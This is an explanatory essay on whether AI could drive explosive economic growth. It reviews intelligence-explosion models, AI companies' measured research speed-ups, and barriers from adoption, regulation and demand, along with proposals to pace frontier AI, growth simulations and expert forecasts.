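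AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and more chips don't shorten that wait. A million AI researchers would also have to share results, avoid repeating one another's work and fit their discoveries together. Better tools, such as software for coordinating AI agents, raise the number who can usefully work at once.

In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast this ceiling rises. If it rises as fast as the research workforce, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology, progress still explodes, though later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate but won't make growth keep accelerating.

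Nobody has measured this for AI research. AI agents should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because new copies need no training and can read one another's records. But the copies share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, to see at what size adding agents stops helping.

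The speed of progress also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that AI can't reach a true singularity unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each round took at least three months, there could be at most four a year. Progress could still be extremely fast, since four tenfold improvements would multiply AI's abilities by 10,000. Long training runs are therefore a good argument against infinite growth but a weaker one against very fast growth.

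### Efficiency against capability

Ord also points out that many of these models describe an explosion of efficiency, not intelligence, because they treat better software as a larger number of equally able AI workers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrates the problem by noting that this assumption implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

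Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets from a chip on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans become a bottleneck. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates capability from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it, and finds the length at which a model fails half the time. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every four months. Judging by the human times on 96 of METR's tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. Only 46 percent of the growth in task length came from better software, which is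 the part that would continue with a fixed number of chips.

| | Returns | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

Both estimates are above 1, though the one for efficiency only barely, so on these figures there would be an explosion in AI software. When Tadepalli varied the inputs over the range of published evidence, both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations. That percentage depends on how wide a range each input is given, so Tadepalli stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the speed of efficiency gains, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

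The result counts against sceptics' expectation that AI will run up against tasks it can't do. Tadepalli's central estimate uses a σ of 0.61 between research tasks, but even at 0.3 the capability returns would be about 1.9. These estimates rest on the assumption that a task's difficulty depends only on its length. METR's tasks come from software and research and have clear measures of success, so progress on them may be weak evidence of progress in research judgement. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments. Dividing the efficiency returns by three, as Ho and Whitfill do with their own estimates, would reduce them from 1.07 to 0.36.

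### Measured speed-up inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI speeds up their own work. These are among the latest, as reported by Cunningham and colleagues and Chan and colleagues:

| Measure | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | From a few percent to over 80% | January 2025 to May 2026 |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Up about 8-fold | 2024 to spring 2026 |
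| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision | From 1% to 26% | March to August 2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that AI used for coding | Up 100-fold | Six months to July 2026 |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own speed-up | About 4-fold | April 2026 |
| Technical workers' estimates in a METR survey | 1.4- to 2-fold | Early 2026 |

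The trend is obvious, but it's unclear how large the speed-up is. Progress may not grow in proportion to the amount of code written, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. A 2025 METR study even found that AI made experienced programmers slower. The 26 percent figure is probably the most informative. If AI did that share of the work for free and σ were 0.5, Benjamin Jones's formula would give a speed-up of about 1.8 times, counting only the cost of researchers. That is well below the Anthropic staff's estimate but within the range of METR's survey.

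AI is also getting better at judging what to do next. In a comparison of decisions in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Arjun Ramani, have used such figures to check whether AI progress is already driving further progress. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their rough calculation, progress would accelerate without any more chips or people if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

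Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If the staff's fourfold estimate is right, each point was worth

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9 percent

A gain of 15 percent per point would have produced about a ninefold speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so AI had probably not reached the threshold during this period. But the 9 percent gain per point is an average, and they expect the gain to be rising. Chan and colleagues also think AI has not yet reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

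### From AI software to other sectors

Even an explosion in AI software could be limited to a few fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so progress in algorithms could accelerate without economic growth accelerating too. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. Progress would be fastest where a computer can check the answers, as in software and mathematics.

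One reason is that useful data can be harder to collect outside AI research. AI agents can quickly test whether a change to an algorithm helps. Chan and colleagues point out that in biology, AI may have to rely on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback. Better software doesn't collect that data, though it might need less of it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow AI system could discover a way for AI to learn on the job from very few examples. This would help robots handle unfamiliar objects and let AI pick up unwritten knowledge at work, so it is probably the best hope for clearing the other obstacles by automating AI research. But they also think narrow AI might struggle to make major breakthroughs of this kind.

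Without such a breakthrough, the limits that Jones and Tonetti calculated would still apply. Unless people changed jobs, even infinitely good cognitive work would raise output only once, by about half if σ were 0.5 and by less if it were lower. Faster invention would raise output further, but progress in laboratory sciences would still have to wait for experiments.

80,000 Hours takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, but expects one to stall without robots. At some point, everyone might have the equivalent of 100 PhDs checking every decision, and another chip would earn less than it cost. AI companies would then have a huge incentive to develop robots. Car factories make about 90 million cars a year, and 80,000 Hours estimates that, if converted, they could make 100 million to one billion human-sized robots instead. The robots would be useful only if they could do the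 work. Better AI software would help with that, but engineers would still have to build the robots and test them in real workplaces.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives rough odds that each feedback loop could keep accelerating by itself, leaving aside regulation and other human limits: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip design and 80 percent for chip production. The software loop is the quickest to start, because companies can use new software almost immediately, while better chips can take years to reach production. The chip production loop has the best odds because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. But it needs machines that can do all the physical work of building a chip factory, and the lack of such machines is one of the obstacles that automating AI research was supposed to clear.

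Explosive progress in AI software would therefore probably not transform most other sectors by itself. It would greatly help the people designing robots, chips and drugs, and might bring capable robots years closer. How quickly the rest of the economy followed would depend on how fast companies could build those machines and get them working.

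## Adoption, regulation and demand

A new robot or drug changes the economy only when people buy it, are allowed to use it and adapt their work to it. The third premise of Ramani and Wang's argument in The Gradient is that people already know how to overcome many of the main limits on growth, but social and political barriers slow or stop new technology.

Firms may take years to reorganise around AI, laws may forbid its use, customers may want a person to do the work, or too few customers may be able to pay. Slow reorganisation mainly delays growth, while a permanent ban or a lasting preference for people can limit how far growth goes.

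### Slow adoption

The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how 25 technologies spread through rich and poor countries over two centuries. New technologies now reach poor countries much sooner after their invention, but the gap in how intensively countries use them has widened. A country with a few hundred tractors has adopted the tractor, even if most of its farmers still plough with oxen. Comin and Mestieri found that differences in intensity explain a large part of the variation in incomes in the twentieth century. Some of the causation may run the other way, since poor countries can afford fewer tractors, but access to a technology clearly isn't enough to ensure its widespread use.

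How much AI raises annual growth depends on how long firms take to adopt it. Suppose AI eventually makes every firm ten times as productive. If firms adopt it fully over ten years, growth will average 26 percent a year. If they take sixty years, about as long as factories took to adopt electricity, growth will average 3.9 percent. To average 18 percent, which counts as transformative in Benjamin Jones's sense, firms would have to adopt it fully within about fourteen years.

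A delay matters less if invention keeps speeding up. If technology improved by 18 percent a year and every firm stayed twenty years behind, output would still grow by 18 percent a year, starting twenty years later.

Firms move slowly partly because somebody has to check what AI produces, which the economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls the "verification tax". His *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) describes how Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, filed a court motion full of invented citations and other AI errors, which the other side's lawyers found. If a lawyer needs ten hours to write a memo but four to check an AI's version, AI that writes it instantly makes the lawyer 2.5 times as fast, and better writing won't raise that figure.

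The tax is low where errors do little harm or are easy to spot. Frey cites a large study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent, with much bigger gains for beginners. The tax should also fall as models make fewer mistakes, and mathematicians have largely removed it for proofs by checking them with software such as Lean. Lawyers have no equivalent, and Frey expects courts, insurers and professional bodies to change more slowly than the models do. He also worries that firms hiring fewer junior staff will eventually run out of people who can check the models' work.

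### Rules that keep machines out

The London Underground shows how a technology can be available for decades and go mostly unused. Trains on its Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since 1968, with someone in the cab to close the doors and start the train. London's Docklands Light Railway opened in 1987 with no drivers' cabs, and by 2012 Paris had converted its oldest metro line to run without drivers. Yet every Underground train still has a driver, and The Gradient quotes the journalist Callum Williams as saying they earn close to twice the national median. Union resistance is only part of the explanation, because converting old tunnels and stations would also be very expensive.

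Ramani and Wang point to housing, energy, transport and healthcare, where regulation and complicated physical work both hold back growth. These sectors make up over a third of the US economy. If rules kept AI out of a third of the economy and it became infinitely productive everywhere else, total output would triple at a σ of 0.5 and rise by 60 percent at 0.3, according to the formula for bottlenecks. If all the displaced workers moved into the protected third and were equally productive there, output would rise ninefold at a σ of 0.5 and nearly fivefold at 0.3. Bans on this scale would therefore limit growth severely, but mainly if people couldn't change jobs.

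Few rules ban AI from a whole sector, however. Businesses in every sector use AI, so the investor Marc Andreessen exaggerated when he said that it is "already illegal for most of the economy". Licensing laws more often require a qualified person to take responsibility for the result. The effect depends on how much work that person has to do. If an engineer must sign off a bridge design that AI produced, the rule might add an hour or several months, depending on whether the engineer has to redo the calculations.

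Planning law is a harder case because a building needs permission no matter how well it is designed. AI may even make permission harder to get. Williams points out that an opponent of a development can use GPT-4 to write a 1,000-page objection in five minutes, which someone then has to answer.

### Work that people want people to do

People may keep doing some jobs because customers want them to. Computers have played chess better than any person since the 1990s, but audiences still mostly want to watch people play. Ramani and Wang point out that healthcare combines emotional support with diagnosis and prescriptions. A machine that diagnosed perfectly might therefore still not replace a nurse.

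A preference for human workers could greatly hold back measured growth through the Baumol effect, but it is a weaker obstacle to invention. Hardly anyone minds whether a person or a machine designed their phone's battery. People might insist on a human only for steps that involve trust, such as persuading patients to join a trial or approving a drug.

Nobody knows how long such preferences will last, or how much people would pay to satisfy them. Someone who says they want a human tutor may choose differently if the human costs $60 an hour and a better AI tutor is free. If such preferences slowed growth, the loss would be smaller than if a ban did, because customers would be getting what they wanted.

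### The demand bottleneck

Most growth models assume that somebody will buy whatever the economy produces. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper published in October by the Bank for International Settlements, questions this assumption. The bank, which central banks own, had set out the argument in its annual report in June.

A firm pays to automate a task only if it expects enough profit in return. That profit depends on sales to consumers, many of whom live on wages. As machines take over more tasks, income moves from workers to the machines' owners, who invest more of it in further AI. Productive capacity therefore grows faster than consumer demand. Firms that look ahead expect too few customers to make the next round of automation profitable, so they don't invest in it. Productivity then stalls, even though the technology could automate more.

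The BIS built a model in which AI can take over a growing share of tasks and workers and capital owners are separate groups. Growth stays at its historical 2 percent a year in one scenario, rises by a fixed amount in another and explodes in a third. In a fourth, the demand bottleneck, it rises at first and later falls below 2 percent. The outcome depends on how far AI profits rely on consumer spending, how quickly competition reduces those profits, and how fast AI products and equipment become obsolete. The BIS considers all three factors uncertain.

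The argument is easy to overstate, because a shrinking share of a growing economy can still be a bigger market. Suppose that workers receive 60 percent of income and spend all of it, while owners receive the rest and spend 30 percent of it. Consumers then buy 72 percent of output. If the workers' share falls to 20 percent, consumers buy only 44 percent. But if output has also doubled, they buy 22 percent more than before. The consumer market shrinks only if output has risen by less than 64 percent. A more plausible version of the argument is that the market could grow too slowly to pay for increasingly expensive automation.

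The economist Alex Imas replies to this kind of argument in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* He finds that output would shrink only under extreme assumptions, though he accepts that weak demand could slow growth. He suggests giving everyone a stake in the growing share of income that goes to capital, through a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) also finds that automation can depress spending and cause a slump, but that central banks can turn the slump into a boom by loosening monetary policy. This is harder in the short run because AI worsens the trade-off between inflation and employment.

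Weak demand does not necessarily slow automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate too much even though layoffs reduce demand. If ten similar firms share a market, one that replaces a worker saves the whole wage but loses only about a tenth of what the worker stops spending. Each firm therefore has a reason to automate even when all ten would do better if they automated less, and more capable AI makes the problem worse. The model covers firms using AI they already have, whereas the BIS scenario is about whether firms invest in the next advance, so both could be right. In either case, demand becomes a serious problem only after machines have taken over a lot of work, so weak demand is a better argument against lasting explosive growth than against AI starting an acceleration.

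### What adoption and productivity figures show

Estimates of the share of businesses that use AI vary a lot depending on who is asked. Census Bureau data used in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) put it at about 18 percent at the end of 2025. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that it had reached a quarter by December 2026 and was above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports a much higher figure from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, while Gallup surveyed employees.

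| Group | Share using AI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US firms (Census Bureau) | 18% | End of 2025 |
| US firms (Census Bureau) | 25% | Reported in December 2026 |
| Businesses in the four-country survey | 69% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| US employees, at least a few times a year (Gallup) | 53% | Third quarter of 2026 |
| US employees, daily (Gallup) | 16% | Third quarter of 2026 |

The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a large bank as one firm each, which probably explains much of its lower figure. It also changed its method in late 2025, as Gowder notes in a summary of Allen's work, so older figures aren't directly comparable. All these surveys count users, which is weak evidence of how much work AI does for them. Economists advising the Federal Reserve called AI use "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh*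 (2026). *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion from a survey of US executives, and found that measured productivity gains were smaller than the executives perceived.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had only small effects on US jobs and productivity so far. Investment in data centres has climbed sharply, as have the prices of some of their parts, such as memory chips. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues attribute this mostly to causes that predate generative AI. Imas disagrees in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, treating a large upward revision to the data, published by March 2026, as a sign of gains from AI.

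We would expect AI to have only small effects on productivity while its use is shallow. Studies of single tasks often find that AI saves 20 to 50 percent of the time. Suppose a quarter of workers save 30 percent of their time on a tenth of their work. The total saving is 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.10, or 0.75 percent of working time. Spread over three years, that would be very hard to detect in national statistics. If everyone used the same AI for half of their work, the saving would be 15 percent. Today's productivity figures are therefore better evidence of how people use AI than of how capable it is.

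They also reflect models that are now out of date, since Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June. The investment boom reflects what companies expect from AI, because building a data centre raises measured output before the centre does any useful work. Carollo and colleagues think large and lasting productivity effects are likely.

Steady productivity growth might even come just before a sudden acceleration. *The Third Great Transition* (Galor, 2026) presents a model in which AI becomes steadily more capable while overall productivity growth hardly changes. Once AI can innovate without people, growth becomes much faster or keeps accelerating. Steady growth therefore doesn't rule out transformative AI, but it doesn't support Galor's theory either, since the sceptics also expect it.

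### More code, few more releases

Software gives a more direct test because programmers adopted AI early and record each stage of their work online. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

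| Stage | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review ("pull requests") | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues think that human work such as reviewing code and managing releases limited the second increase. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage is 0.25. At that value, unlimited AI work on tasks that make up half of a project's costs would raise output by only 26 percent.

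This is some of the best evidence that bottlenecks are real, because it measures how AI, rather than older machines, combines with human work. It also fits the low σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. But Demirer and colleagues observed developers soon after they got new tools, before most teams could reorganise around them. The effects grew with each generation of tools up to early 2026, when the data end, and the newer agents also help at later stages than autocomplete did. Moreover, σ describes only the stages that still need people, so AI that could review code reliably would remove one of the main bottlenecks without changing σ.

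Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More apps have been launching since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen. A growing share of these apps find almost no users. It's unclear from the data whether they are bad or people need more time to discover them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI could be saving money without any new app appearing.

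### Ways around the barriers

An established firm's slowness to adopt AI matters less if a new firm can take its customers. A start-up can build its whole operation around AI and has no old departments to reorganise. But it still has to win an audience, and the app data show that this has become no easier, even though launching a product is now easy. A new hospital or power company also needs the same permits as an old one.

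AI can also help firms get permits by drafting safety documents and finding the relevant rules, and it can plan how a firm should reorganise. But regulators then receive more applications, and opponents can use the same tools. The lawyer Preston Byrne expects AI to make contracts longer, because the first draft can cover 1,000 unlikely events that the two sides then argue about for weeks. Whether AI speeds up approvals will probably depend on whether regulators use it as much as applicants do.

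Competition between countries could matter more, because transformative growth doesn't require every country to allow AI everywhere. If a country with 1 percent of world output grew by 30 percent a year while the rest grew by 2 percent, it would produce as much as all the others combined in about 19 years, though it would need to import chips and raw materials on a huge scale. Other governments would have a strong reason to copy it long before it caught up. Comin and Mestieri's findings are a reason for caution, because many poor countries have lagged behind for generations despite seeing how much richer others had become.

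Large gains can also change the law, but this can take anywhere from a few years to several decades. Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in 2010, and California created a legal category for such companies three years later. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and no president ordered the aviation regulator to lift the ban until 2025. Uber had many satisfied customers before regulators decided how to treat it, whereas the ban prevented supersonic flights over land from gaining any. AI software can often spread as Uber did, but new drugs and power stations usually can't, because they need approval before anyone uses them.

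### Deliberate slowing

Some delay in adoption may be a good idea. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that gradual adoption can be best for society when a technology's harms are uncertain and its users don't bear all of them. Waiting gives people time to learn about the harms before the technology becomes hard to give up.

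In 2026, people in the AI industry began asking for something similar in AI development. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the call.

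In November, Amodei outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). AI companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host independent evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let leading companies shape the rules in their own favour.

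The wait would slow progress much more during an intelligence explosion than at an ordinary pace. If each round of improvement took 180 days, waiting 60 to 90 days would slow progress by a quarter to a third. If automated research cut a round to 30 days, the same wait would slow progress by two-thirds to three-quarters. Ord's arithmetic shows that the three or so to four rounds that would then fit into a year could still bring enormous progress if each were large.

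Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different limit at the end of November. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes their plan, in which AI companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Any such limit would also have to cover companies in other countries. Otherwise, companies that ignored it could overtake those that complied.

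## How soon: simulations, forecasts and markets

Transformative AI could be very hard to achieve and still arrive soon if AI improved fast enough. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81 percent of the tasks in American private business in 2023. If machines keep taking over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, as they have since 1950, they will reach 99 percent in about 170 years. At 4 percent a year, it would take about 70 years, and at 23 percent, about 11.

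### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti also used their account of past automation to simulate the future. They assume strong bottlenecks (a σ of 0.3) and steeply diminishing returns to research (a β of 3). They also assume that people get better at their own tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose largely by introspection.

They ran the model with two sets of numbers, one based on past trends in private business continuing and the other on machines in every sector improving as fast as they have in the computer industry.

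| | Past automation continues | Every sector improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Remaining human tasks automated per year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 9.6% by 2040 |

In the slow simulation, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. For the next 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3 percent of them forever. In the fast simulation, however, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

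These figures come from a March 2026 draft that Jones and Tonetti marked as preliminary. In a talk that May, Jones showed growth reaching 13 percent by 2040 in the fast case, while the slow case barely changed. The fast case is evidently sensitive to small changes in the inputs, so its dates are only a rough guide.

The fast simulation's first few years also didn't match actual growth. The simulation starts in 2020, and growth passes 6 percent by 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts actual US growth at an average of 2.4 percent a year for 2021 to 2025. If the economy joined the fast path in 2027, each stage would come about seven years later, and growth would approach 10 percent around 2047 on the March figures.

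### Which objection would change the result most

Dominic Coey lists several things missing from the model in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, including research aimed at the bottlenecks. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI speeding up its own development. AI might also make it easier for scientists to build on earlier work, which would lower β. Companies might be able to add digital workers much faster than the human workforce grows, and data from past decades can't show what would happen then. Coey doesn't build a model with these changes, so he doesn't estimate a growth rate of his own.

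Two rough formulas from Jones and Tonetti's paper help to compare the objections. The first gives Φ, the number that measures how strongly new ideas lead to further ideas:

Φ ≈ [0.5% + x/(1−σ)] / 3%

Here x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and 3 percent is the economy's initial growth rate, including population growth. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes after roughly

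1 / [(Φ − 1) × g] years

where g is the initial growth rate of income per person. At the historical x of 1.7 percent, Φ is just below 1. Raising x to 2 percent would push Φ above 1, but if g is 2 percent, the explosion would still be about 400 years away. With an x of 10 percent it would be about 13 years away. These times are probably too short, since the formula gives 23 years for the fast simulation and the full model takes 40. By comparison, lowering β from 3 to 2 while keeping x at 1.7 percent would leave the explosion more than a century away.

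The most important objection is therefore that the past may be a poor guide to x. Aiming research at bottlenecks would also matter because it would help machines take over the hardest tasks sooner. Modelling AI ideas separately could also make a large difference, as in Davidson and colleagues' six-year singularity, though that result assumed no bottlenecks.

Bayesian Investor reaches a similar conclusion and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. It attributes nearly all of the difference from Jones's forecasts to when general-purpose robots arrive, which it expects around 2030, while Jones's slow simulation implies the 2040s or later. It also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

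Bayesian Investor's main evidence is the rapid growth in the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which the blog predicts will carry over to physical work. But those tasks mostly involve software and research. Jones's counterexample is driverless cars, which are still rare more than 20 years after the Pentagon's research agency held a race for them in 2005. The lab robots that wake graduate students to deal with spills also suggest that AI is lagging behind at physical work. Neither example rules out a sudden improvement in robots, but AI's progress on computer tasks is not enough evidence to expect one by 2030.

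### Growth forecasts from economists and the AI industry

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree with technologists that AI's capabilities are exploding, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, though they don't present it as a forecast.

They contrast this with much higher figures from people in or close to the AI industry. Amodei has said that AI could push growth to roughly 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the coming decade could see growth of 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but two doublings in a decade would require only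 15 percent.

Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. The table shows how much output would grow if each rate lasted that long:

| Annual growth | Output after 15 years, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|
| 2% (recent trend) | 1.3 |
| 4–5% (Moll and Imas) | 1.8–2.1 |
| 10–15% (Amodei) | 4.2–8.1 |
| 30% (Aschenbrenner) | 51 |
| 100% (doubling every year) | About 33,000 |

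This is a good check on careless forecasts, but a large multiple is not in itself an argument against fast growth. Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion if machines replace labour quickly. They argue that five assumptions all have to hold for double-digit growth to happen in practice:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, instead of on things that still need people or scarce materials.
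- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

Most of these correspond to Ramani and Wang's premises about bottlenecks and social barriers, though cyber incidents are an addition. The last assumption may not be necessary, since automating production alone raises growth to 24 percent in Trammell and Korinek's model.

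Amodei and Aschenbrenner mainly dispute Ramani and Wang's fourth premise, that smarter AI won't necessarily remove the other obstacles. Aschenbrenner expects automated AI research to lead quickly to superintelligence. Moll and Imas could accept almost everything Amodei and Aschenbrenner say about AI's abilities and still expect single-digit growth, because most of their own five assumptions concern the rest of the economy.

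They have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet is a weak test of their baseline, since they would win it even if growth reached 12 percent.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Charles Jones, whose slow simulation has growth of 2.5 percent by 2075, also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), in which growth could reach 15 percent by 2030. The paper, written for Anthropic, sets out three scenarios without attaching probabilities to them. All three use a σ of 0.5 and differ mainly in how much AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it helps.

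| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Resulting share of all tasks | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of tasks, and that people used it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. In the extreme scenario, use would have to double roughly every nine or ten months to reach 30 percent of all tasks by the start of 2030. The substantial scenario needs a doubling about every 14 months. Regular surveys of AI use should therefore show well before 2030 whether the extreme scenario is still possible.

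The extreme scenario doesn't depend on robots or much faster invention. In the model, AI affects only cognitive work, and by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, because physical tasks still limit research and its benefits build up slowly. Korinek and colleagues think this figure is probably too low because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation.

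The 15 percent growth comes mostly from a one-time shift of a lot of office work to AI within a few years. Cognitive occupations employ about 62 percent of American workers. Once AI had taken over most of their work, growth would have to slow unless robots or faster invention sustained it.

The scenario also requires extensive construction, since the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. If the supply of capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, AI would raise GDP by 21 percent instead of 32. Korinek and colleagues assume a strong response because companies can build computing capacity in a year or two.

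They also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do and how people will use it. Putting the answers into the model gave a median growth rate of 5.3 percent in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. However, respondents did not predict growth themselves, and about 30 percent expected AI to save no time even on tasks suited to it.

### Surveys of experts

Karger and colleagues asked for growth forecasts directly, between October 2025 and February 2026. Their sample included 69 economists, 52 people who worked in AI companies or AI policy, and 38 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Respondents also said how fast the economy would grow if AI progress were rapid. In this scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people do them, and robots can help in any home or factory.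 The table shows the median forecasts of average annual growth over the five years before each date:

| Group | By 2050, overall | By 2030, if AI progress is rapid | By 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. Even if they were certain of it, their forecast for 2050 would rise by only one percentage point, so most of them would not expect 30 percent growth from capable robots alone. They based their forecasts on slow adoption, ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

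Karger and colleagues find that the experts' disagreement comes mostly from different beliefs about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less from beliefs about how quickly AI will improve. In terms of Ramani and Wang's argument, the experts differ more about bottlenecks and social barriers than about technical hurdles. The survey predates AI's mathematical results in the autumn of 2026, but it is still useful because those results mainly bear on how quickly AI is improving.

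The economists' median of 3.5 percent is still hard to reconcile with Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth explodes once machines do every task. Some of the difference arises because the rapid scenario covers only most tasks and describes what AI can do, not how widely people use it. The forecasts also vary widely around the medians. Combining the economists' individual forecasts for the rapid scenario gives a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4 percent by 2050, and AI experts thought very high growth was even more likely. Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey, so the sample may not be typical.

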